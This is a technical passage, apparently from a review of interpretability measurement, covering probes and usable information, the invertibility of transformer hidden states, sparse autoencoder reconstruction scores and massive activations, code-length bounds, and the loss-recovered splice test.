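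Both anomalies come from imperfect probes. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) expresses the error in the estimated gain as the difference between two KL divergences, which measure how far each probe is from the true label probabilities. If the probe on BERT's states is further from its optimum than the probe on the control, the estimate is too low. So the experiment measured what a certain kind of network could learn from a given number of labels, which does vary between representations. Pimentel and colleagues end by calling for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract.

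### Recovering the prompt

Their theorem assumes that no two sentences share a state. They argued that a coincidence is vanishingly unlikely because there are countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this assumption for decoder-only transformers, the kind behind most current language models, in which each position depends only on the text up to that point. They showed that, with probability one, the function from a prompt to the state at its last token is injective, meaning that different prompts always give different states.

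The proof concerns the distance between the last states of two fixed prompts as the model's weights vary. If the model's components are smooth enough (real-analytic, which covers the common GELU activation), this distance is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set of no volume, like a curve on a plane. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that separate the two prompts, which rules out the first case. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, there are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that give any pair the same last state still form a set of no volume. Random initialisation from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, therefore avoids this set with probability one. A step of gradient descent can't map a region with volume into a set without any, so the result still holds after any finite number of training steps.

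These idealised conditions require the weights to be real numbers with unlimited precision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) notes that the guarantee does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, both ordinary parts of training. A designer can also break injectivity deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

Experiments agree with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in models including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, and found no two that were identical. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts whose states were closest together, and again found no collisions. Von Strauss found none in Llama 3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the states to 8 bits per entry. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in deeper layers.

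Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts exactly, with an algorithm called SIPIT. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces that state. It then does the same for the second token, given the first, and so on. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, a tenth of them random strings, it recovered every token from GPT-2's states, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. It uses gradients to choose candidates; trying them in random order took over an hour. The algorithm needs the states at every position of a layer. The theorem guarantees that the last state alone determines the prompt, but finding the prompt efficiently from that one vector is still an open problem.

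How much text can be recovered from a hidden state depends on how much computation the search uses. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) search for an input vector that reproduces each of GPT-2's last-layer states, then look for the nearest real tokens. A small search recovered 35% of ten-token web prompts exactly, a larger one recovered 66.9%, and the largest, with 2,000 search steps and 10,000 candidate tokens per position, recovered 97.5%. Common function words caused most of the errors because their embeddings have many close neighbours. The prompt samples differed in size, but the model was the same throughout, so nearly all of the rise from 35% to 97.5% is due to the reader.

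### Why recoverable is not the same as readable

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the information was still present. This follows from their theorem for information about the input, but it is much less helpful to someone who wants to know what a model has worked out.

SIPIT runs guesses through the model and checks whether the result matches the state, without interpreting the state. A match recovers the prompt, which the person studying the model usually had already. The match can also depend on tiny differences. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two last-token states at the first layer was 0.001. Spread evenly over the vector's 4,096 entries, that is a difference of about 0.000016 per entry, and the theorem doesn't imply that later layers respond to it.

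The theorem also applies to a network at random initialisation. An untrained model therefore holds as much information about the prompt, and about every property of the prompt, as a trained one, as in the small classifiers of Goldfeld and colleagues. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give a more extreme example, in which a table assigns each sentence its own arbitrary whole number. The number has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation of the sentence, but it is useless without the table.

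The couplet about the carrot shows the difference. Claude computed its state at the line break from the prompt, so the prompt and the model's weights determine everything in that state about the planned "rabbit". Anyone with both could work it out by running the model. A person who reads only the first line can't work it out, but a decoding of the state might contain the word "rabbit".

### Naming the reader

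Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the reader part of the definition. They fix a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed readers, such as all linear probes or all networks of a given size. Each reader $f$ takes an input $x$ and returns a probability for every label, written $f[x](y)$. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any reader in the family can achieve:

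$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

The symbol "inf" means the minimum, or the value that the family can approach as closely as one likes. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y|\varnothing)$ is the same quantity for readers that receive no input and must guess from the label frequencies. Usable information, written $I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y)$, is the amount by which the input lowers this loss:

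$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y|\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X)$$

The family must satisfy a condition called "optional ignorance". For any prediction a reader in the family can make, some reader in the family must be able to make the same prediction while ignoring the input. This ensures that receiving a state never makes the family's best predictions worse, so usable information is never negative. A linear probe meets the condition because training can set its weights to zero.

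If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ is smaller, processing the data can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which anyone with unlimited computation can decrypt, so the encrypted text and the plain text have the same mutual information with the sender's plans. For a reader that understands English but can't break codes, decryption raises the usable information from almost none to a lot.

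The data processing inequality fails here because a restricted family $\mathcal V$ may not contain the processing step. Suppose a function $t$ decrypts the message and a reader $f$ predicts the label from the result. Combined, $t$ and $f$ form a single reader of the encrypted message. If every function is allowed, this combined reader is already available, so decrypting in advance gains nothing. If $\mathcal V$ contains $f$ but not the combined reader, decrypting in advance makes a better prediction possible. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops the same idea without a labelled task, by measuring how much structure a computationally limited observer can learn from data. It also concludes that computation can create information for such an observer.

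Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information in high dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the estimation error, which typically halve with four times as many examples if the family of readers has limited complexity. Usable information is defined by the best reader in the family and, unlike codelength, doesn't reflect how many labels it would take to find that reader.

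### A label that is the product of two signs

Suppose a state has two entries, $a$ and $b$, each +1 or −1 according to an independent, fair coin toss. The label is their product, $y = ab$, so it is +1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ. Both labels are equally likely and the state determines the label, so the mutual information between state and label is 1 bit.

A linear reader computes a score $s = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ and gives the label +1 the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The two states with label +1 get the scores $c \pm (w_1 + w_2)$, and the two with label −1 get $c \pm (w_1 - w_2)$, so both labels have the same average score, $c$, whatever the weights. Log loss is a convex function of the score, so spreading the scores around their average can only raise the loss. The best linear reader therefore sets $w_1$, $w_2$ and $c$ to zero and predicts 50% every time. Its loss is 1 bit,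 the same as without the state, so the usable information is 0 bits.

A reader can be more accurate than guessing and still have a higher loss. With $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and $c = -1$, the reader puts three of the four states on the right side of 50%, so it is 75% accurate. But it is confidently wrong about the fourth, which raises its average loss to 1.44 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing 50% every time.

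A network with two hidden units solves the problem. One unit computes $\max(0, a+b)$ and the other $\max(0, -a-b)$. Their sum is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 10 gives scores of +10 and −10, for a loss of about 0.00007 bits. Larger multipliers bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information for this family is 1 bit.

Now suppose the next layer of the model does this calculation and writes the product into a third entry. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but the usable information for a linear reader rises from 0 to 1 bit. The layer adds no information for an unlimited reader, but it does the calculation that a linear reader could not do.

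### What a state adds to another source

Researchers often want to know what a state contributes beyond something simpler, such as the identity of the word. They usually probe both and subtract the simpler one's score from the state's. Hewitt and colleagues show how this can mislead. For example, a state might encode parts of speech only for ambiguous words like "saw". Because most words are unambiguous, a probe on this state would do worse than one on word embeddings, and the difference would be negative even though the state contains exactly the information the embeddings lack.

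Their method, conditional probing, gives the baseline $B$ to both probes. One probe receives $B$ together with the state, and the other receives $B$ with zeros in place of the state. The difference in loss estimates the conditional usable information:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y|B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y|B,h)$$

The state's score then doesn't drop because the state lacks information the baseline already provides. For mutual information, subtraction and conditioning give the same answer if the baseline is a function of the state, which is why Pimentel and colleagues could use the simpler method. With a restricted reader, the answers can differ because information that is easy to read from the baseline may be hard to read from the state.

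Hewitt and colleagues tried this with linear probes on ELMo, the recurrent language model from the previous section. Its first contextual layer had 0.20 bits more usable information about parts of speech than the word embeddings when measured by subtraction, and its second had 0.16. The figures were 0.22 and 0.20 when measured by conditioning. Half of the gap between the layers under subtraction therefore came from information about the word itself, which is harder to read from the second layer. In RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers when measured by subtraction, but the part not available from the embeddings persisted much deeper when measured by conditioning. Conditioning did not change the trend for named entities or sentiment.

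### Conditioning on the decoding

The same formula could measure what a decoding leaves out. Hewitt and colleagues condition on word embeddings and do not apply their method to decodings, so this use is an inference from their work. The mathematics allows it: *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the conditional quantity as the usable information beyond a variable $W$, and $W$ can just as well be a label, a list of features or a paragraph. With $D$ for the decoding,

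$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Y \mid D) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y|D) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y|D,h)$$

is the drop in loss when a reader that already has the decoding also receives the original state.

Suppose the property is grammatical number, with 1 bit of entropy. A reader given only a text description of the state has a loss of 0.6 bits, and a reader given both the description and the state has a loss of 0.2 bits, so the description leaves out 0.4 bits. The description alone provides 0.4 usable bits and the two together provide 0.8, so the description captures half of what this family of readers could get. Dividing by the label's full entropy instead would give a score of 40%. The method therefore supplies a denominator that is otherwise hard to obtain, the information available from the state, but only for the chosen readers and property.

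The choice of readers can hide an omission completely. If the decoding in the example with two signs reports only $a$, a network with two hidden units has a loss of 1 bit with the decoding alone and practically none once it also receives the state, so the decoding has left out the full bit. A linear reader has a loss of 1 bit in both cases, so measuring with it shows no omission.

A decoding can also be easier to read than the state. If it includes the product $ab$, a linear reader gets 1 bit from the decoding but 0 from the state alone, because whoever produced the decoding did the multiplication. This is useful, but it means a decoding can score above 100% of the state's own usable information, and its score partly reflects the decoder's work. The same concern applies to language models that describe states in prose, since they may infer things that the state doesn't contain.

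When the decoding is text, the reader has to take in both a paragraph and a vector. It needs its own language model to process the paragraph, and that model's abilities become part of $\mathcal V$. With limited data, the larger input may also make this reader harder to train. The estimate could then be negative, as it was for BERT in Turkish.

### When the reader computes the answer

The probe's two hidden units extract 1 bit, whether the signs of $a$ and $b$ agree, from a state that contains only $a$ and $b$. The probe does the multiplication, so the claim that the model "represents whether the signs agree" describes the probe at least as much as the model. Pimentel and colleagues can accept this because they are asking about mutual information, and $a$ and $b$ determine whether the signs agree. But it is a serious objection to a powerful probe if the question is what the model has already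 computed.

A result about causal abstraction, a different method, shows how far this can go. Researchers using this method test whether a network carries out a given algorithm by mapping the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's states and then intervening on them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the mapping may be arbitrarily complex, then under mild conditions any algorithm can be mapped perfectly to any network. In the experiments, even randomly initialised networks almost perfectly matched algorithms they had never learned. The fitted mappings also worked on new inputs, so simple memorisation of the training examples doesn't explain the matches.

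One response is to limit the probe's capacity. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) argues that a probe with few parameters can't fit many labels by itself. If $N$ balanced yes-or-no labels have $N$ bits of entropy and the probe's weights hold $P$ bits, the probe's accuracy can exceed 50% by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{P/N}$. With 10,000 bits of weights and a million labels, Pinsker's inequality limits accuracy to about 56%. The paper infers that any higher accuracy must come from information already in the model.

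This rules out memorisation, but not computation by the probe. The bound assumes that the probe's input doesn't help predict the labels. Here it does, because the state supplies both signs. The rule is short, so the network with two hidden units needs only a handful of weights to compute every label correctly from those signs, however many examples there are.

A better reply is to report results for a range of readers. *Pareto Probing* (2020) plots each probe's accuracy against its complexity and keeps those that no other probe beats on both counts. The curve through these points describes the representation better than any single probe does. The same can be done with usable information. Here are the two versions of the state from the example, without and with the product in a third entry:

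| Reader | State contains $a$ and $b$ | State contains $a$, $b$ and $ab$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| One hidden unit | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
| Two hidden units | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Unlimited | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The 0.31 arises because a single unit can separate one of the four states from the other three. This determines the label for that state and leaves two-to-one odds on the label for the rest. Someone who tested only the largest probes would find no difference between the two versions, and someone who tested only linear probes would wrongly conclude that the first contains no information about the label.

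It helps to draw the same curve for the input text and for an untrained copy of the model. For a property of the text, injectivity means all three curves meet once the reader is unlimited. Any difference with simpler readers reflects how the trained model has made the property easier to read. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) includes a comparison of this kind, in which probes should do well on the trained model and badly on copies with randomly reset weights. If a probe does equally well on both, it is probably computing the property itself.

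The curve still requires a scale for complexity. *Low-Complexity Probing* counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's parameters, which makes different kinds of probe comparable, but the count depends on how precisely one stores each parameter. *Pareto Probing* also summarizes the curve as a single number, the volume under the frontier, which is defined only if one caps the complexity. Raising the cap gives more weight to powerful readers, so the summary again depends on a choice of how powerful a reader to allow, which the curve was meant to make visible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends linear maps where there is reason to expect the model to store a feature linearly, and otherwise some trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

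The definition by Xu and colleagues still requires naming a property $Y$, but $Y$ can be a vector as well as a label. If the readers are linear and their predictions are bell curves of a fixed width, log loss becomes squared error, and usable information becomes the amount of variance in $Y$ that a linear regression explains. If $Y$ is the hidden state and $X$ is the decoding, usable information then measures how much of the hidden state a reader could rebuild from the decoding.

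## How much of the vector does the decoding rebuild?

We can measure without labels how closely someone could rebuild the vector $h$ from the decoding alone. Most published scores of this kind are for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which produce a decoding and a reconstruction together.

### From a state to features and back

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns a state into a list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into a vector. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use this version:

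$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

1. The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b$ from the state.
2. It computes a provisional strength for each of the $m$ features in the dictionary, as a weighted sum of the state's entries. There are usually many times more features than entries.
3. TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.
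4. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results and the offset.

In a small example, the state is (3.1, 3.9), the offset is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses these same directions as its weights, so the strengths are 3.1, 3.9 and 0.6 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 4.98. With $k = 1$, the decoding is "feature 3 at 4.98". The reconstruction is 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98), and the residual is about (0.11, −0.08).

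Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to minimize the squared length of the residual. Older SAEs have no fixed $k$. They set negative strengths to zero, and a penalty on the sum of the strengths pushes most of the others to zero. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead give each feature its own learned threshold, so the number of active features varies from token to token. Researchers call the average number of active features $L_0$.

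### What share of the variance?

The squared error means little by itself, because multiplying all states by ten multiplies it by a hundred. It needs a comparison with someone who has no decoding and must guess the same vector $c$ every time. With $\bar h$ for the mean state, that person's average error is

$$\mathbb{E}\|h - c\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|h - \bar h\|^2 + \|\bar h - c\|^2$$

The best guess is therefore $c = \bar h$, and the error that remains is the total variance of the states. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is the share of this error that the reconstruction removes:

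$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, always guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Some papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 minus this score.

Using the zero vector instead of the mean as the baseline adds $\|\bar h\|^2$ to the denominator. Suppose the variance is 100, the mean state has length 30, and the reconstruction error is 20. The score is 1 − 20/100 = 80% against the mean and 1 − 20/1,000 = 98% against zero. A decoding that always returns the mean has no information about any particular state, but it scores 90% against zero, compared with 0% against the mean.

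The formula pools all states before dividing, but one can also compute a score for each state and average the scores. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) uses both conventions, averaging the relative error over samples and pooling the squared error over the dataset. The two scores can differ widely. Suppose 99 states lie at a squared distance of 100 from the mean, each with a reconstruction error of 30, and one more lies at a squared distance of 1,000,000 with an error of 1,000. The pooled score is 99.6%, which mostly reflects the one distant state, while the average score is 70.3%. The average can be distorted by a state very close to the mean, because its denominator is tiny. At a squared distance of 1, an error of 30 gives a score of −2,900%.

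Gao and colleagues reduce the effect of giant states by normalizing every state before computing the error. They subtract the average of a state's entries from each entry, then scale the result to length one. Every state then has roughly the same weight, but the score no longer reflects whether the decoding captures a state's length. Anyone who wants to recover the original vector has to store that length separately.

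### One direction with nearly all the variance

Many language models produce giant states, in which a few entries take enormous values. These states occur at a few positions, often the first token of the text. The massive activations attract attention from other positions and can be mostly independent of the input. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measures their effect on FVE.

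Massive activations can put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), which is the direction along which the states vary most. Let $w_1$ be its share of the variance. The unexplained fraction then splits into two parts:

$$1 - \text{FVE} = w_1\,(1 - \text{FVE}_{\text{PC1}}) + (1 - w_1)(1 - \text{FVE}_{\text{rest}})$$

SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so nearly all of the error lies in the other directions. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, dividing $1 - \text{FVE}$ by $1 - w_1$ gives the unexplained fraction in those directions. For example, if PC1 has 99% of the variance, an FVE of 99.8% means that the SAE leaves about 20% of the remaining variance unexplained.

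Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on a middle layer of each model, with four times as many features as the state has entries and 64 active features per token:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | FVE | FVE outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78.3% |

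The SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B has the highest FVE in the table and the lowest FVE outside PC1.

The choice of tokens matters too. Leaving out the first position lowers PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where massive activations also occur at other positions. Passage length also has an effect, because first tokens make up a larger fraction of short passages. One released SAE for Pythia-160M had an FVE of 97.6% on 128-token passages and 88.1% on 2,049-token passages. Outside PC1, it did slightly better on the long passages (82.2% against 80.6%).

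*Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team's collection of SAEs for seven of its models, filtered out extremely long states during training but does not give the cutoff. For one of these SAEs, at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan found an FVE of −2% over all tokens and 76% after removing the 0.8% of tokens with the longest states. At layer 18, removing such tokens lowered FVE from 77% to 67%. An FVE for this model therefore means little without knowing which tokens it includes.

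Delisle and Tan propose removing PC1 before training and adding it back to the reconstruction, which takes one extra number per state. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the error outside PC1 by 34%. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the standard SAE's 64 active features partly point along PC1, which leaves little capacity for anything else. In the other models, the error reduction was at most 5%.

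They also tried whitening, which rescales the states so that their variance is more even across directions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this lowered the error outside PC1 by 39% but raised the total error to 2.4 times its previous value. Judged by FVE alone, whitening would have looked like a failure. However, the model uses PC1 to direct attention, so PC1 isn't noise, and it makes sense to report the FVE both with and without it.

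### Perfect reconstructions from different features

Even a perfect FVE does not determine which features an SAE has learned. Delisle and Tan prove this for states that vary along one direction, $h = a v$, where $v$ has length one. (Take $a$ as positive here; negative values need a second set of features pointing the other way.) A dictionary could contain $v$ itself, with strength $a$. It could also contain two directions that lean away from $v$ on opposite sides:

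$$d_+ = \cos\theta \, v + \sin\theta \, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta \, v - \sin\theta \, u$$

Here $u$ is perpendicular to $v$. If both features have strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is exactly $a v$. This works for every $\theta$ between 0° and 90°, so infinitely many dictionaries rebuild the state without error. Replacing $u$ with a direction perpendicular to both $u$ and $v$ gives a dictionary whose features have a cosine similarity of $\cos^2\theta$ with the original ones, which is 0.25 at 60°.

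At that angle, removing one of the two features leaves an error of $a^2$, as large as the error from removing both. Each feature therefore looks essential, although a different dictionary could omit it. Trained SAEs show the same pattern. Delisle and Tan ranked SAE features in GPT-2 by how much removing them harmed the model's predictions. Of the top 50, 47 had no counterpart in an SAE trained from different random weights, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

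TopK training does not favour any of these solutions, because it limits the number of active features but not their strengths. The two tilted features have a total strength of $a/\cos\theta$, which is always more than $a$, so a penalty on the sum of the strengths favours $v$ itself. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features that recur between runs from 6% to 95%. The reconstruction error changed by less than 1%, so FVE is nearly the same whether or not the features recur.

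### How long is the code?

FVE also doesn't account for the size of the decoding. More active features generally explain more variance, and reconstruction becomes trivial once there are nearly as many active features as entries in the state. Limiting the number of active features isn't enough to fix this. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate feature for each state, so it could rebuild every state perfectly with a single active feature while revealing no structure.

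Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, therefore measure the decoding in bits. They imagine a sender who transmits the active features to a receiver who has the decoder. For each active feature, the sender must state which of the $m$ features it is, which takes $\log_2 m$ bits, and give its strength to a precision of $B$ bits. The length of the code is then at most about

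$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 m)$$

An SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 features, 65 of them active, explains 93% of the variance. With 7 bits for each active feature's strength and 14.6 to identify the feature, the code takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. The true minimum is lower, since the order of the features doesn't matter, which saves about 300 bits, and common features can have shorter codes. The receiver also needs the dictionary, which contains 19.2 million numbers. At 8 bits each, that adds about 154 bits per token over a million tokens and almost nothing over a billion.

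Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this with two extremes. Sending all 768 entries of the state at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. The sparsest possible dictionary has one feature for each 128-token text, and they put its code at 13,993 bits. That figure seems to come from multiplying the bits for the index by 7 instead of adding 7. By their own formula the code takes 1,999 + 7 = 2,006 bits, which is still longer than the SAE's code but much shorter than the raw vector. (Such an index amounts to sending the text itself.)

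One proposal is to fix a tolerable error and choose, among the SAEs that meet it, the one with the shortest code. On images of handwritten digits, SAEs with large dictionaries and few active features learned features that resembled whole digits from the dataset, while those with small dictionaries and many active features learned point-like fragments. The SAE with the shortest code was in between, and its features resembled pen strokes that could be part of several digits.

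Fewer active features don't always make a shorter code. Suppose two independent features, A and B, are each active on 10% of tokens. An SAE could learn these two features, or three features for "only A", "only B" and "both". The second option has fewer active features on average, 0.19 per token instead of 0.20, but if the sender encodes each feature separately, it takes slightly more bits per token, 0.95 instead of 0.94. If A and B always occur together, the feature for "both" is enough and takes 0.47 bits per token.

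A decoding can also be short and accurate but hard to interpret. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) study simplified states that are sums of concept directions. If two concepts usually occur together, one feature that points along their sum can rebuild both, with errors only when one occurs alone. Under their assumptions, whenever the best SAE at a given sparsity mixes concepts like this, an SAE with one concept per feature needs more active features to match its error. In a small simulation, features that began close to single concepts turned into mixtures as training reduced the error.

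### What 150 tokens could convey at best

The length of a code limits how much variance it can explain. Shannon worked out this limit for an unstructured signal, in which every entry follows an independent bell curve (a Gaussian) with the same variance $\sigma^2$. To send such a signal with a mean squared error of $D$ per entry, one needs at least

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}$$

bits per entry. The ratio $D/\sigma^2$ is the unexplained fraction of the variance, so at best

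$$1 - \text{FVE} = 2^{-2R}$$

Each additional bit per entry halves the typical error, which divides the squared error by four. One bit per entry allows an FVE of 75%, and two bits allow about 94%.

Suppose the state has 3,584 entries, as in Qwen-2.5-7B, and the decoding is a text of 150 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000. Each token carries at most $\log_2 150{,}000 \approx 17.2$ bits, so the text holds at most about 2,580 bits. That is 0.72 bits per entry, which limits the FVE to $1 - 2^{-1.44}$, or about 0.63. At half the bits per token, which is closer to readable prose, the limit drops to 0.39. To reach an FVE of 0.90, a text would need about 5,950 bits, or 346 tokens even at 17.2 bits each.

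Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the GPT-2 comparison above is slightly unfair, because the SAE loses 7% of the variance and the alternatives lose none. Under the same formula, if the 768 entries had no structure, an ideal code that also lost 7% would need about 1,473 bits, hardly more than the SAE's 1,405. Much of the apparent saving over 5,376 bits could therefore come from allowing some error. But the ideal code would be unreadable, while a person can examine the SAE's features one by one.

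Real states have structure, so a text can do better than this limit. Suppose 100 of the 3,584 dimensions share 90% of the variance equally, and the rest share the other 10%. The best code first uses about 415 bits to reduce the error in the 100 large dimensions to the level of the others, then spreads the remaining 2,165 bits over all 3,584 dimensions. With the same 150 tokens, the highest possible FVE rises from 0.63 to about 0.96.

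Massive activations are the extreme case. PC1 accounts for 99.9% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B, so about 5 bits for the position along that direction, which a single token can encode, are enough for an FVE of 99.8%.

Even outside PC1, the variance is spread very unevenly. Delisle and Tan found that the next 64 principal components of the Qwen states contained 41% of the remaining variance, although they make up less than 2% of the dimensions. An SAE with 64 active features explained 68%, but unlike the 64 fixed components, it can use different directions for each state.

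*Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) also indicates how compressible real states are. A learned code for an early layer of GPT-2 kept the model's next-token predictions equally good on average with only 150 bits per token, compared with 12,288 for the uncompressed state. However, good predictions do not require a high FVE, and 150 bits would allow an FVE of only 24% for an unstructured state of this size.

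### Scores of released dictionaries

Delisle and Tan also tested publicly released SAEs on Wikipedia text. The table below shows some of their results for middle layers. The code lengths use the formula of Ayonrinde and colleagues with 7 bits per strength. The Gemma and Llama figures exclude start-of-text tokens, and the Qwen figures exclude the 0.8% of tokens with the longest states.

| Model and layer | Dictionary size | Active features | Code length | FVE | FVE outside PC1 |
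|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, layer 13 | 16,384 | 61 | 1,285 bits | 88% | 73% |
| Gemma-3-1B, layer 13 | 65,536 | 60 | 1,389 bits | 89% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 16,384 | 127 | 2,671 bits | 82% | 72% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 131,072 | 110 | 2,640 bits | 85% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 32,768 | 32 | 704 bits | 63% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 131,072 | 35 | 842 bits | 68% | 68% |
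| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 65,536 | 50 | 1,150 bits | 67% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 65,536 | 100 | 2,300 bits | 72% | 72% |

Outside PC1, these SAEs leave about a quarter to two-fifths of the variance unexplained. Some of this remainder may be information that a better dictionary would capture, but its size doesn't show what it contains.

A larger dictionary adds fewer bits to each token's code than more active features do. For Llama-3.1-8B, a dictionary four times as large adds 138 bits per token and raises FVE by about 5 points. For Qwen3-8B, doubling the number of active features also raises FVE by about 5 points but adds 1,150 bits per token. These figures come from different models, and they leave out the bits needed to send the larger dictionary once.

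Larger dictionaries bring diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of SAEs for GPT-4. By this formula, an SAE with 32 active features would leave about 20% of the variance unexplained however large its dictionary became. The formula must fail at some size, since an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every state, but the 20% limit may well hold for any dictionary that someone could train.

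He et al. trained SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B with target $L_0$ values of 80 and 160. The difference in FVE, averaged over layers, was small. But when they put the reconstructions back into the model, its predictions were generally better with 160 active features.

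## How much of the model's performance survives when the decoded state is put back?

The splice test replaces the hidden state with its reconstruction partway through a run, then runs the remaining layers to measure how the reconstruction error affects the model's predictions. Variance explained doesn't measure this, because it counts equally large errors the same in every direction, whether or not the model uses that direction.

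The test takes three runs over the same held-out text, as *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes:

1. Run the model normally and record its average loss, $L_{\text{original}}$.
2. Run it again, but at the chosen layer compute the reconstruction $\hat h$ of each state, write it in place of $h$, and continue. The average loss is now $L_{\text{rebuilt}}$.
3. Run it a third time with a vector of zeros in place of each state. This gives $L_{\text{deleted}}$.

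Loss recovered is the share of the damage from deletion that the reconstruction avoids:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than deleting the state, and a negative score means it is worse. The test normally replaces the states at every token position. The later layers get their input only from the residual stream, so information missing from the reconstructions cannot reach them.

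### What counts as deleting the state?

Suppose the loss is 3.0 nats with the original state, 3.4 with the reconstruction, and 11.0 with the state set to zero. Loss recovered is then (11.0 − 3.4)/(11.0 − 3.0), or 95%. Replacing the state with the mean state instead of zeros usually raises the loss less. If that gives a loss of 7.0, loss recovered is (7.0 − 3.4)/(7.0 − 3.0), or 90%, even though the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.4 nats in both cases.

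As with variance explained, a decoding that always returns the mean state gets credit under the zero baseline, and here it scores 50%. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues consider the mean a better justified baseline, partly because an SAE's score then falls to zero as its active features disappear. But they used zeros, following earlier work, and the practice has continued. *Aligned Training* (2026) measures variance explained against the mean state but loss recovered against zeros, so a score of zero means something different for each measure.

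Replacing a hidden state with zeros can harm the model far more than just removing the state's information would. Rajamanoharan and colleagues list Gemma-7B's loss, normally 2.54 nats, after zeroing the whole residual stream and after zeroing only what a layer's attention heads or its MLP adds to it. The MLP is a small network that processes each position separately.

| Layer | Residual stream zeroed | MLP output zeroed | Attention output zeroed |
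|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.15 | 2.78 | 2.73 |
| 13 | 30.36 | 2.59 | 2.56 |
| 20 | 19.59 | 2.69 | 2.57 |
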